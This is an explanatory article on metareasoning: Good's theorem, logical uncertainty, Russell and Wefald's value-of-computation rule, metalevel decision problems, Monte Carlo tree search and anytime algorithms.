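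Good published the corresponding theorem for free evidence in 1967. Its forerunners include an unpublished note that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms extended Good's theorem to an agent that thinks about a subject without making any observation.

The assumption about averages fails if the agent has a biased model of its own thinking. Suppose a chess program values a knight move at 10 and a bishop move at 8. It predicts that a deeper search will either leave the knight move at 10 or reduce it to 7, with equal probability, and won't affect the bishop move. After the search, it would play the knight at 10 half the time and the bishop at 8 otherwise, for an average of 9. The search seems to lose a point, even if it uses no resources.

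If the prediction is right, the present estimate of 10 is wrong. The program predicts that its estimate of the knight move will average 8.5 after more thought, so it should value the move at 8.5 now. The search then raises the expected value from 8.5 to 9. Sezener calls this agreement between present and expected future estimates a form of coherence. A program that violated it might buy a bet for 10 while predicting that it will later value the bet at 8.5.

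Bias can also make a program overestimate the value of thinking. Suppose the estimates of 10 and 8 are right, and a search would change the bishop move's estimate to 5 or 11 with equal probability. The search is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 11 − 10 = 0.5. If the program wrongly predicts 8 or 14 instead, it calculates a value of 2. If the time the search takes is worth 1 point, the program will run the search for a calculated net gain of 1 point, but will actually lose half a point on average.

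Thinking isn't guaranteed to help an agent, even if its estimates are unbiased on average. Suppose the agent betting on π uses a faulty routine that always returns the wrong digit. The routine returns 0 and 1 equally often, so the agent's later probability still averages 0.5, and the inequality above still holds for its estimates. But the agent will choose the digit only when it is actually 0. Its true expected payment is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, half what it would have got without thinking.

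To rule this out, Skyrms requires the agent to trust each of its possible later beliefs. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of 0.8, then on that supposition it must give the statement 0.8 now. This condition is stronger than requiring the averages to match. In Skyrms's example of a failure, a prisoner of the *Star Trek* villain Khan expects a worm in the brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.

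Good's theorem also depends on which decision theory the agent uses. Skyrms's example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. Evidential decision theory values an action partly by what it indicates about the world, so it recommends taking only the closed box. An agent that follows this theory would refuse a free look inside, because it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and that would be evidence that the closed box was empty.

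*Can free evidence be bad* finds another exception, for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers. This matters for computation because procedures like the one in Protos produce ranges. Horvitz and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the range, but an agent that left its belief as a range might lose Good's guarantee. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's general conclusion false. The proof is safest when applied to an agent that has precise beliefs, trusts its own reasoning, and can think without affecting what its actions would achieve.

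### Can an agent coherently doubt a mathematical fact?

All these calculations assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to facts that logic already settles, which the usual axioms of probability forbid. This matters because one of the main arguments for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to a claim about a digit of π, anyone who has calculated the digit can offer it such bets. It isn't clear why an agent with incoherent beliefs should trust an expected utility calculated from them.

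Russell and Wefald remarked in 1991 that philosophers had not yet found axioms that would suit limited agents without inviting a charge of incoherence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this remark and adds that later attempts, such as Halpern and Pass's in 2011, still used probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations.

One reply, based on Hacking's approach, is that losing to someone who knows more doesn't show that an agent is irrational. Anyone who has seen a coin land can win bets against someone who hasn't, and a person who has calculated a digit has the same kind of advantage. On this view, an agent is incoherent only if it accepts bets that it could recognize, from what it already knows, as certain losses. Like the axioms it defends, this reply doesn't determine which probability the agent should start with or account for the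 resources that computing uses.

Garrabrant and colleagues do constrain the probabilities, by treating an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. A slow process proves theorems one after another, while traders look for mispriced shares. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy (one that can be generated in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books because it excludes traders who simply know an answer that would take too long to compute.

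They also give an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it sets prices at which the traders' combined demand is zero. If there is no quick way to predict the later digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each one being a 7. It often learns such patterns long before it could calculate the digits.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs over their present ones, and in the limit they expect no net change in their probabilities from further thought. These properties are versions of the two conditions in the previous argument, so they partly justify applying Good's theorem to pure computation. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm can take an impractically long time to reach that point.

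Logical induction doesn't account for the resources that computing uses either. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that good reasoning about logical facts might have, and say that their algorithm has the first 12. The algorithm is inefficient, and it can't concentrate on refining the probabilities of statements that matter for a decision. *ARCHES* also notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

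Oesterheld and colleagues do not assign probabilities to mathematical facts. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which consists of a recommended option and a predicted reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis's predicted reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent must also keep testing that hypothesis. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

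Suppose each decision is between a remote binary digit of π and a sure payment of x, where x varies. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The agent receives exactly x whenever it follows this recommendation, so it must eventually expect at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this recommendation earns more than promised on average, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.5. To earn what it expects, it has to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5. It therefore learns to take a sure 0.6 without calculating any digits, although the theory doesn't guarantee that it will choose correctly in the first thousand bets.

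In this theory, the designer sets a limit in advance on how much computing time the hypotheses may use, and the agent needs slightly more than that to consider them all. The agent can't choose to spend more time on some problems than on others. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us how best to use, for example, ten hours of a particular computer's time on whatever problem we give it.

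Howard's method, as Horvitz and Hay apply it, subtracts the cost of each computation from its expected benefit, but it starts from probabilities that it doesn't justify. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would take the cost of thinking into account. In 2017, *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* still described a complete decision theory with computational costs as a goal.

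## How is the value of a computation calculated?

Howard's method values a single computation on the assumption that the agent acts as soon as it ends. Usually an agent has many computations to choose from and can follow one with another. For this situation, Russell and Wefald proposed a control rule that Schut and Wooldridge give in two steps:

1. Perform the computation with the highest expected net value (benefit minus time cost), and repeat until no computation has a positive net value.
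2. Take the default action.

Each result can change the default action and the value of the remaining computations, so the agent has to recalculate after every step. Almost all the difficulty in applying the rule is in calculating the values it needs.

### Complete and partial computations

Russell and Wefald call a computation complete if the agent commits itself to a physical action when it ends, and partial if the agent may go on computing. A complete computation is worth the utility of the action that results. The worth of a partial computation S depends on what the agent does next:

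U(S) = Σ P(T) × U(α_T, S + T)

Here T is a possible series of further computations, P(T) is the probability that the agent performs it, and α_T is the action the agent takes after T. S + T means S followed by T, so the utility accounts for the delay from both.

Suppose the company director can run a quick simulation whose delay loses 2 points. No result of this simulation alone would change the director's plan to cut spending. But there is a 40% chance of a promising result, after which the director would run a detailed simulation with an expected net gain of 10 points. The quick simulation has a net value of −2 when treated as a complete computation, but 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 when treated as a partial one.

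A series of computations can be any length, so an agent can't average over them all. Russell and Wefald made two simplifications. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the agent compares single steps instead of whole series. Under the single-step assumption, it values each step as if it were a complete computation. An agent that makes both assumptions follows a myopic policy and would skip the quick simulation.

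The agent doesn't know the true utilities, so it applies Howard's method to its estimates of them. In a board game, a computation often changes the estimate of only one move. If the current best move is worth m, and the program's new estimate x for some other move has probability density p(x), the expected benefit is

∫ p(x) (x − m) dx, over all x above m

Suppose the program estimates that its best move is worth 4, and a search would change another move's estimate to 0, 2 or 7 with equal probability. Only the 7 would change the program's choice, so the expected benefit of the search is (7 − 4) / 3 = 1. Searching the best move helps only if its estimate falls below the second-best move's. If the best move's estimate is equally likely to fall to 2 or rise to 6, and the second-best move is worth 3, the expected benefit is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. The rise to 6 adds no benefit because the program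 would have played that move anyway.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that an agent can do arbitrarily badly by choosing the most informative computation instead of the most valuable one. Suppose an agent has to answer two yes-or-no questions. The answer to the first is equally likely to be yes or no, and a mistake loses 0.01 points. The answer to the second is yes with probability 0.1, and a mistake loses 1 point. Settling the first question provides one bit of information and is worth 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 points. Settling the second provides less than half a bit but is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points.

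### Early results in Othello

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tried their rule on the board game Othello. Their program played against one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. Both programs judged positions with the same formula. Russell and Wefald's program won convincingly and examined far fewer positions, but they also showed that the single-step assumption doesn't hold in general.

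A year later, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell calculated the value of smaller steps. Instead of examining every reply to a move at once, the program could examine one reply and then decide whether the next was worth the time. Often it isn't, because once the program finds a reply that makes the move worse than the current best one, examining more replies can only lower the move's value further. Those computations are therefore worth nothing, and alpha-beta search skips them for the same reason.

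The improved program won six of eight games against an alpha-beta search that looked six moves ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to measure playing strength precisely, and the position counts exclude the time the program spent valuing its own computations, but luck is unlikely to explain a 60-to-1 difference in positions examined.

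### Thinking as one decision problem

Hay and colleagues dropped the two simplifications and described the whole course of thinking as a single decision problem. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. In their metalevel decision problem:

- The state s is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far.
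- In each state, the agent can perform another computation or stop.
- A computation costs c and adds its result to the list. The probability of each result depends on the results already there.
- Stopping pays max μᵢ(s), the expected utility of the option that looks best at that point.

A fixed c fits computations of equal length when the time cost depends on length alone. If N is the number of computations that the agent performs before stopping, a policy is worth

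V(s) = E[max μᵢ(s_N) − cN]

where s_N is the state in which it stops. The best policy compares two numbers in every state: the payoff from stopping, and the value of the best computation, counting everything the agent might do afterwards. In symbols, its value satisfies

V(s) = max { max μᵢ(s), max over E of [−c + Σ P(e | s) V(s, e)] }

where E is an available computation, e is one of its possible results, and (s, e) is the list with that result added. Tuisov observes that solving such equations is generally as difficult as solving the problem that the agent was thinking about in the first place.

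### A case small enough to solve

Hay and colleagues study one version that a computer can solve exactly. Option A is worth 0.5 for certain. Option B pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each simulation of B succeeds at the same rate as the real option. After s successes in n simulations, B has an expected payoff of (s + 1) / (n + 2).

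Before any simulation, B is worth 0.5, the same as A. One success would raise B to 2/3, and one failure would lower it to 1/3, so the agent would take A instead. The two outcomes are equally likely, so after one simulation the agent expects 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 7/12. That is 1/12 more than it expects now, so the simulation is worth running only if c is below 1/12.

Suppose c is 0.01 and the first simulation succeeds. If the second fails, B's expected value will drop from 2/3 to 0.5, level with A. No result of the second simulation can make A the better choice, so the myopic policy assigns it zero value and stops. After a first failure, a success could only bring B back up to 0.5, so the policy stops then too. In this problem, the myopic policy never runs a second simulation, however small c is.

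The answer changes if the agent looks two steps ahead. After the first success, it could run a second simulation, and then a third only if the second fails, which has a probability of 1/3. If the third also failed, B's expected payoff would fall to 0.4, making A better by 0.1. The chance of both failures is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so this plan raises the expected payoff by about 0.0167. Subtracting 0.01 for running the second simulation and an average of 0.0033 for the third leaves a net gain of about 0.0033.

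After five successes and one failure, B is worth 6/8 = 0.75. Another failure would lower it only to 6/9 = 0.67, and it would take five in a row to bring it below 0.5, so the myopic value is again zero. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, stopping is right, because even knowing B's exact success rate would be worth only about 0.005. But if a simulation cost 0.00001, running 20 more would raise the expected payoff by about 0.0022 for a total cost of 0.0002.

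The myopic policy can err only by stopping too early. Its value for a computation is what the agent would get by performing it and then stopping, and the best policy can always do at least that well. So whenever the myopic policy continues, the best policy does too. Hay and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the myopic policy would stop in the current state and in every state reachable from it, the best policy stops now.

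This converse limits how long the agent should think. If A is worth λ, the (n + 1)th simulation of B can raise the expected payoff by at most λ(1 − λ) / (n + 3). If λ is 0.5 and the cost of a simulation, c, is 0.01, this bound equals the cost when n is 22. From then on the myopic policy always stops, so the best policy runs at most 22 simulations.

Working backwards from the 22nd simulation shows that the best policy is to simulate until successes and failures differ by two, or until the agent has run five simulations. After subtracting c for each simulation, this policy gains 0.077 on average, compared with 0.073 for the myopic policy. The difference is small because c is high here. If c is 0.001, the myopic policy still runs one simulation and gains 0.082, while an agent that always runs nine gains 0.105.

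### When there is no maximum

The previous section's bound, the value of perfect information divided by c, limits only the average number of computations. In the case just solved, perfect information is worth 0.125, so when c is 0.01 the average is at most 12.5 computations. Hay and colleagues add that a policy with an infinite average has a value of minus infinity. The best policy is therefore certain to stop eventually, but there may be no fixed limit on how many steps it takes.

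Their example changes only the agent's belief about B, whose success rate is now equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. After s successes and f failures, the odds in favour of 2/3 are 2 to the power s − f, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. When c is 0.005, the best policy is to continue while the difference is −1, 0 or 1 and stop at −2 or 2.

An agent that starts level has a 4/9 chance of being level again after two simulations. It is then exactly as uncertain as when it began and has as much reason to continue. The chance of still being level is about 3 in 10,000 after 20 simulations, and it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. On average, the agent runs only 3.6 simulations.

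With the uniform prior, this can't go on forever. An agent that has seen 500 successes and 500 failures has good reason to think that B succeeds about half the time, so the choice between the options no longer matters much. In the second example, one option is always clearly better, and a long tie doesn't help the agent find out which.

### Why no index rule works

Choosing what to compute would be simpler if the agent could score each option using only what it knows about that option, and always compute about the option with the highest score. Mathematicians call such a score an index. John Gittins proved in 1979 that the best policy for one large class of problems is to always choose the option with the highest index.

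Hay and colleagues give a small example in which no index can work. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Option 3 is a fallback of known value. The agent can pay 0.2 to find out exactly what option 1 is worth, and the same for option 2. The expected results, assuming that the agent makes the best choices after its first step, are:

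| Value of the fallback | Act now | Examine option 1 first | Examine option 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The agent should examine option 1 first if its fallback is worth 0, but option 2 first if its fallback is worth 1. An index would put the two options in the same order both times, since the options themselves haven't changed. The order changes because finding out that option 2 is worth only 0.25 helps an agent that has something better to take instead. An agent with a fallback of 1 can take the fallback, while an agent with a fallback of 0 would have to do another computation to examine option 1.

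Economists know a problem with the same structure as Pandora's problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and finally keeps one prize. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, explain that Martin Weitzman solved one version in 1979. In that version, the searcher must open a box before taking it, and an index does work. A box's index is the number σ for which the expected excess of the prize over σ equals the cost of opening the box:

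E[max(v − σ, 0)] = cost

The searcher opens boxes in decreasing order of σ and stops when it finds a prize larger than the σ of every unopened box. In the example above, σ is 1.1 for option 1 and 1.35 for option 2, so the searcher would always open option 2 first.

A thinking agent can take an option it hasn't examined, and does so whenever it acts by default. Laura Doval studied this version of Pandora's problem in 2018 and found a case with three boxes in which the prize in the first determines which of the other two to open next. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no fast method finds it in every case. They also gave a reasonably fast method for getting as close to the best policy as one likes. Although an optimal policy is hard to find, Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem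 with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that there is always a simple one, which uses just two fixed orders of inspection and switches between them at most once.

### The blinkered policy

Hay and colleagues propose the blinkered policy as a compromise between the myopic policy and the best one. The agent considers any number of further computations, as long as they are all about the same option. It treats the best of the other options as a fixed fallback, which turns a choice among 25 options into 25 problems like the one with A and B. The agent solves each problem, performs the most valuable computation, and then calculates again.

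In the problem with A and B, the blinkered policy is optimal because the agent can simulate only one option. In general, its value for a computation lies between the myopic value and the true one. In the example with the fallback of 1, its value for examining option 2 first is 1.175. The true value is 1.20, because the agent could still examine option 1 after an unfavorable result for option 2. The blinkered policy still ranks the options correctly for both fallbacks.

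The method requires each computation to inform the agent about only one option. A chess player who works out that their king is in danger learns something about nearly every move, so the 25 problems would no longer be separate.

### A simulated trial is different from a real one

Programs that choose moves by simulation mostly use another method, which comes from bandit problems. In these problems, a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and has to decide which to play next. Each play gives information about a machine, but it also wins or loses money. A gambler who plays a bad machine to learn about it gives up what a better machine would have paid.

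A simulation uses the same amount of computing whether the simulated option is good or bad. This can reverse a decision. Suppose drug A is known to work for 60% of patients, and every success rate for drug B is equally likely. A doctor treats two patients in turn. Giving both of them drug A produces 1.2 expected successes. Trying B on the first patient produces 0.5, and the doctor can then give the second patient whichever drug looks better, for another 0.633. The total is 1.133, which is less than 1.2, so the trial isn't worthwhile.

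Now suppose the doctor has one patient and an accurate computer model of drug B, and that running the model once is as bad as losing 0.01 successes. Running it raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.633. This gain of 0.033 is larger than the loss, so running the model is worthwhile. Simulating drug A would be pointless, because the doctor already knows how often A works. In a bandit problem, by contrast, choosing A is useful because it is the safe way to earn a reward.

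A gambler in a bandit problem wants low cumulative regret, which is the total lost over all plays by not choosing the best machine each time, whereas a program choosing a move needs only low simple regret, which is the loss from its final choice. Sezener notes that a bandit rule avoids simulations likely to have poor results, even when those simulations would help the program choose a better move.

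The best-known bandit rule in this field is UCB1, which tries the option with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln N / nᵢ)

where N is the number of trials so far and nᵢ is the number for option i. The second term is a bonus for options that the agent has seldom tried. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied the rule in 2006 to Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program builds a tree of possible moves and judges them by playing out random continuations. Their method, UCT, uses UCB1 at every position in the tree to decide which move to simulate next.

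UCT finds the best move if it has unlimited time, and it helped to produce the first strong Go programs. Tuisov derives it from the value of computation through a series of approximations. These include treating the choice at each position in the tree as a separate problem and replacing the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value. The approximations make the rule quick to compute, but they leave out the size of the gap between the best moves and the chance that a discovery deep in the tree will affect the move played. UCT also has no rule for stopping, since UCB1 assumes an endless series of trials.

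### Tests with 25 options and in Go

Hay and colleagues compared these policies on random problems with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate. They ran 1,000 trials over a wide range of simulation costs. They measured loss as the gap between the chosen option and the best one, plus the cost of all the simulations. The blinkered policy lost significantly less than any other. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice, so it gained little from lower simulation costs. UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, so it must also have been choosing less useful simulations.

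Researchers had no reliable prior probabilities for the value of a move in Go, so they used upper bounds on the value of further simulations, based on how far an average of random results is likely to shift. The bound for a move falls quickly as the program simulates it more often. For example, if the leading move wins 50% of its simulated games and another wins 40%, a further simulation of the trailing move is worth at most about 0.0025 after 100 simulations and about a billionth after 1,000.

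A version of Pachi, a strong Go program of the time, used this rule only to decide which of the immediate moves to simulate, and used UCT for choices deeper in the tree. It stopped simulating when no simulation could be worth more than a millionth, and saved its unused simulations for later moves.

The modified program played against Pachi's ordinary UCT version on a 9 × 9 board, with between 5,000 and 15,000 simulations per move and 1,000 games for each setting. It won the most games, 64%, with 10,000 simulations per move. Its advantage was smaller at the low end of the range because stopping early led to bad moves, and at the high end because the simulations it saved did little to improve its play later in the game.

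A 64% score over 1,000 games is well beyond chance. However, UCT was not Pachi's strongest mode. The researchers chose it because the extra features of the stronger modes would have obscured the comparison. The result dates from 2012, four years before a program beat one of the best human Go players, and is of interest today because it compares the two rules.

### Valuing a computation when there are later choices

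The Go program treated each immediate move as an option with a fixed value. Sezener objected that a move's value depends on how well the agent will play afterwards, which more thinking can improve. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) extends the theory to plans where a move's value can change in this way.

Suppose there are two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five. Each box contains an unknown amount of money, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a visitor may enter one room and take one box. If the visitor has to choose a box without looking, each room is worth 0.5. If the visitor can look in all the boxes after entering, the first room is worth 0.75 and the second about 0.97, because five boxes are more likely to include at least one with money in it.

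The static value of an action is what the action is worth if the agent does no more thinking after it. The dynamic value is what it is worth if the agent resolves all its remaining uncertainty before each later choice. The true value is somewhere between the two. Sezener and Dayan define the value of a computation as the amount by which it is expected to raise the highest static value, or the highest dynamic value.

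Their definition also corrects a fault in the earlier formula, which assigns a computation a positive value only if it might change the next action. Suppose a player can move left or right. Moving right is worth 4. After moving left, the player can continue with x, worth 6, or y, worth 5. A simulation would change the estimate for y to 8 or 2 with equal probability. The player will move left in either case, so the earlier formula assigns the simulation a value of zero. But half the time the player will continue with y and get 8 instead of 6. The static value of moving left rises from 6 to an average of 7, so the simulation is worth 1 point. Sezener and Dayan prove that a policy using the earlier formula with static values may never find the best action, even with an unlimited number of computations.

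One set of tests used artificial trees with 128 uncertain end points and at most 128 simulations. When the end points had related values, the static version of the method chose better actions than all its rivals, partly because only it used those relations. When the values were unrelated, it tied for first place with a Bayesian form of UCT. In a small version of peg solitaire, the static version did best with few simulations, while the dynamic version matched the best rival with many.

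These comparisons count simulations but not the computation used to choose them. Sezener and Dayan acknowledge that choosing can take a lot of computation, and that their method may be worthwhile only when each simulation does too. Most researchers have settled for methods that need less computation. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), which extends the metalevel problem to agents that don't know how their environment works, finds that recent studies have mostly used greedy or approximate solutions, or kept to small problems. *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each branch of the tree and explores the branch with the highest draw. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay had a program learn its own rule for choosing computations, starting from UCT.

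### What game-playing programs took from this

One part of the argument has become common practice. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by self-play, chose its simulations with a relative of UCT. According to *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025), researchers pointed out in 2022 that the number of simulations is usually known in advance, so a program should aim for low simple regret when choosing its next move. The resulting method, Gumbel search, replaces the bandit rule at the top of the tree with a procedure called Sequential Halving.

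Sequential Halving divides the simulations equally among several rounds and drops the weaker half of the remaining moves after each round. With 8 moves and 48 simulations, there are three rounds of 16. Each move gets two simulations in the first round, the best four get four more each, and the best two get another eight each. The program therefore uses most of its simulations to compare the leading moves, and simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one.

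*MiniZero* (2023), which compares such programs on Go, Othello and Atari games, describes Gumbel search as a way to improve training with few simulations. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses it to find exact solutions to optimisation problems, and justifies the choice by the same distinction between simple and cumulative regret. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tests Gumbel and standard versions of AlphaZero against each other on chess and 9 × 9 Go with various numbers of simulations.

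Sequential Halving needs no prior probabilities and no estimate of what the agent gives up to run a simulation, which makes it much easier to use than the blinkered policy. For the same reason, it doesn't assess whether a simulation is worth running. It runs all 48 simulations even if one move is clearly best after the first 16.

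## How can an agent know how long its own thinking will take?

How much an agent loses by waiting for a computation depends on how long the computation takes, but the agent has to decide whether to run it before knowing that. In the ventilator case, a complete analysis was worth running only if it took less than 15 minutes, so the doctors needed to forecast its running time as well as its benefit. The running time can be much harder to forecast. An agent searching for a factor of a large number may know exactly what the factor would be worth but have little idea when it will find one.

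Some running times are easy to forecast. A game program that always runs 48 simulations, each taking a hundredth of a second, needs about half a second per move. It is hard to forecast the running time of a computation that ends only when it finds something, such as a proof or a timetable without clashes.

### Answers that improve with time

An agent can avoid part of the problem by using a procedure it can interrupt. Dean and Boddy coined the name "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that an agent can suspend and resume with very little overhead, that returns some answer whenever the agent stops it, and whose answers improve in a regular way as it runs. Horvitz developed essentially the same idea under the name "flexible computation". Protos was an example, since its bounds on a probability were usable at every stage. Many methods of numerical approximation also work this way.

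With an anytime algorithm, the agent doesn't need to know when the procedure will finish, only how good its answer is likely to be after a given time. This relation is the algorithm's performance profile. Dean and Boddy describe four main shapes, which the following invented numbers illustrate:

| Type of improvement | How the answer's value grows | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
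| One-shot | Nothing for 4 seconds, then 80 points | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Linear | 10 points a second, without limit | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Piecewise linear | 20 points a second for 4 seconds, then constant | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Diminishing returns | Each second closes half the remaining gap to 80 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 79.7 |

An ordinary program that prints its answer at the end has a one-shot profile. Dean and Boddy point out that such a program does well if the agent nearly always has the same amount of time. With exactly four seconds, the one-shot procedure in the table scores 80 points and the one with diminishing returns scores 75. But if the agent has two seconds half the time and eight seconds the other half, the one-shot procedure averages 40 points and the other about 70. The shapes of the profiles also matter when an agent divides its time among several problems, because they determine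 where the next second will help most.

In all four shapes, more time never makes the answer worse. Dean and Boddy give an exception, a robot whose only set of sensor readings goes out of date while it deliberates. Language models may be another. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that each combination of model and task has a "critical length" of reasoning, beyond which responses are less likely to be correct. However, the paper compared responses whose lengths varied naturally. The long ones may have been worse because the model had already made a mistake and was backtracking, in which case cutting them short would not have helped.

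### Gathering a profile from past runs

To build a profile, a designer runs the algorithm on many sample problems and records the quality of its answer at fixed intervals. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, describe the usual result, a table of probabilities Pr(q | t) that the answer has quality level q after running time t. If 300 of 1,000 sample runs had found a route within 10% of the shortest after five seconds, the table would list a probability of 0.3 for that quality and time.

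The agent can then choose a running time before it starts. If U(q, t) is the utility of having an answer of quality q at time t, the best choice is the t that maximizes

Σ Pr(q | t) × U(q, t)

Gathering the data for a profile can take far longer than solving the problem the agent cares about. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) note in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that a profile often requires more than a thousand solved problems, which can mean days or weeks of computing. The designer has to run the algorithm to completion on each problem, so the method may be infeasible for the hardest ones. Changing the algorithm or the computer makes the old profile unreliable. The designer also has to guess what kinds of problem the agent will meet, and a profile that is right on average may still be wrong for a particular problem.

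### When similar problems take very different times

Many profiles give only the average running time. That is enough to calculate the expected harm from delay if each minute does the same harm and the agent always lets the computation finish. But the average can mislead an agent that is able to give up early.

In the ventilator example, treating the patient immediately is worth 75 points, and a complete answer after t minutes is worth 90 − t. Suppose that in past cases the analysis took 2 minutes 60% of the time and 37 minutes the other 40%. The mean is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 37 = 16 minutes. A complete answer after 16 minutes is worth 74 points, so an agent that knew only the mean would skip the analysis and treat the patient immediately.

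An agent that knew the distribution would run the analysis for two minutes and treat her if it hadn't finished by then. An answer after two minutes is worth 88, and treating her two minutes late without an answer is worth 73. The plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 73 = 82 points, or 7 more than treating her immediately. (This assumes that a slow analysis is no more likely for patients in respiratory failure than for others.)

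Restarting the analysis might do better still. Suppose the analysis makes random choices, such as which part of the network to simplify first, and bad choices cause the long runs. If the agent restarts every two minutes until an attempt finishes, each attempt has a 60% chance of finishing. The agent needs 1/0.6 = 1.67 attempts on average, which take 3.3 minutes, and the plan is worth about 86.7 points. If the patient's case itself causes the long runs, every attempt will be slow and restarting only wastes time.

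Real running times can be much more uneven than this. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines a heavy-tailed distribution in the standard way, as one where the chance of a run lasting longer than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose this chance is 1/t, where t is in minutes and at least 1. Half of all runs finish within two minutes, but a run that has already lasted 100 minutes has an even chance of lasting another 100. The mean is infinite, so if an agent averaged its past running times, occasional enormous runs would keep raising the average and it would never settle.

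The evidence for restarts comes mostly from programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods* reports 20,000 runs of one such program on random problems. Most runs took time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but a tiny fraction found a solution in time that grows only linearly. If one run in 1,000 is this fast, a program that abandons slow runs and restarts needs about 1,000 attempts on average. That can be far quicker than finishing one typical run, although the number of attempts also grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

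The gains from restarting vary a great deal. According to *Counting-Based Search* (2014), restarts largely avoid heavy tails as long as each attempt explores a different part of the search. In its tests, though, restarts hurt every method on one type of problem, Market Split. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* calculated restart times for another solver and found an average speed-up factor of only 1.39 on recorded runs.

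### Revising the forecast during the run

In the ventilator example, the agent initially expects the analysis to take 16 minutes. If it has no answer after two minutes, it knows that this is one of the long runs and that 35 minutes remain. An initial forecast can therefore become badly wrong, and the agent can improve it by monitoring the analysis as it runs.

Hansen and Zilberstein use a "dynamic performance profile", Pr(q′ | q, Δt), which gives the probability that an algorithm whose current answer has quality q will reach quality q′ after running for a further time Δt. Suppose a route planner's answer after one minute is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80 points. On average, a second minute would raise a 40 to 70, but an 80 only to 84. Each minute of planning carries a 10-point penalty.

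A planner that fixed its running time in advance would do best to choose two minutes, for an average of 77 − 20 = 57 points. A planner that checked its progress after one minute would stop if it had reached 80 and continue if it had reached 40, for an average of 0.5 × (80 − 10) + 0.5 × (70 − 20) = 60 points. Checking also takes time, so Hansen and Zilberstein's method calculates both how often to check and when to stop.

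The planner has to judge how good its answer is, which can be difficult when the shortest possible route is unknown. A route of 260 kilometres is excellent if the shortest is 250 and terrible if it is 100. Programs often compare their answer with a bound instead, for example by proving that no route is shorter than 240 kilometres.

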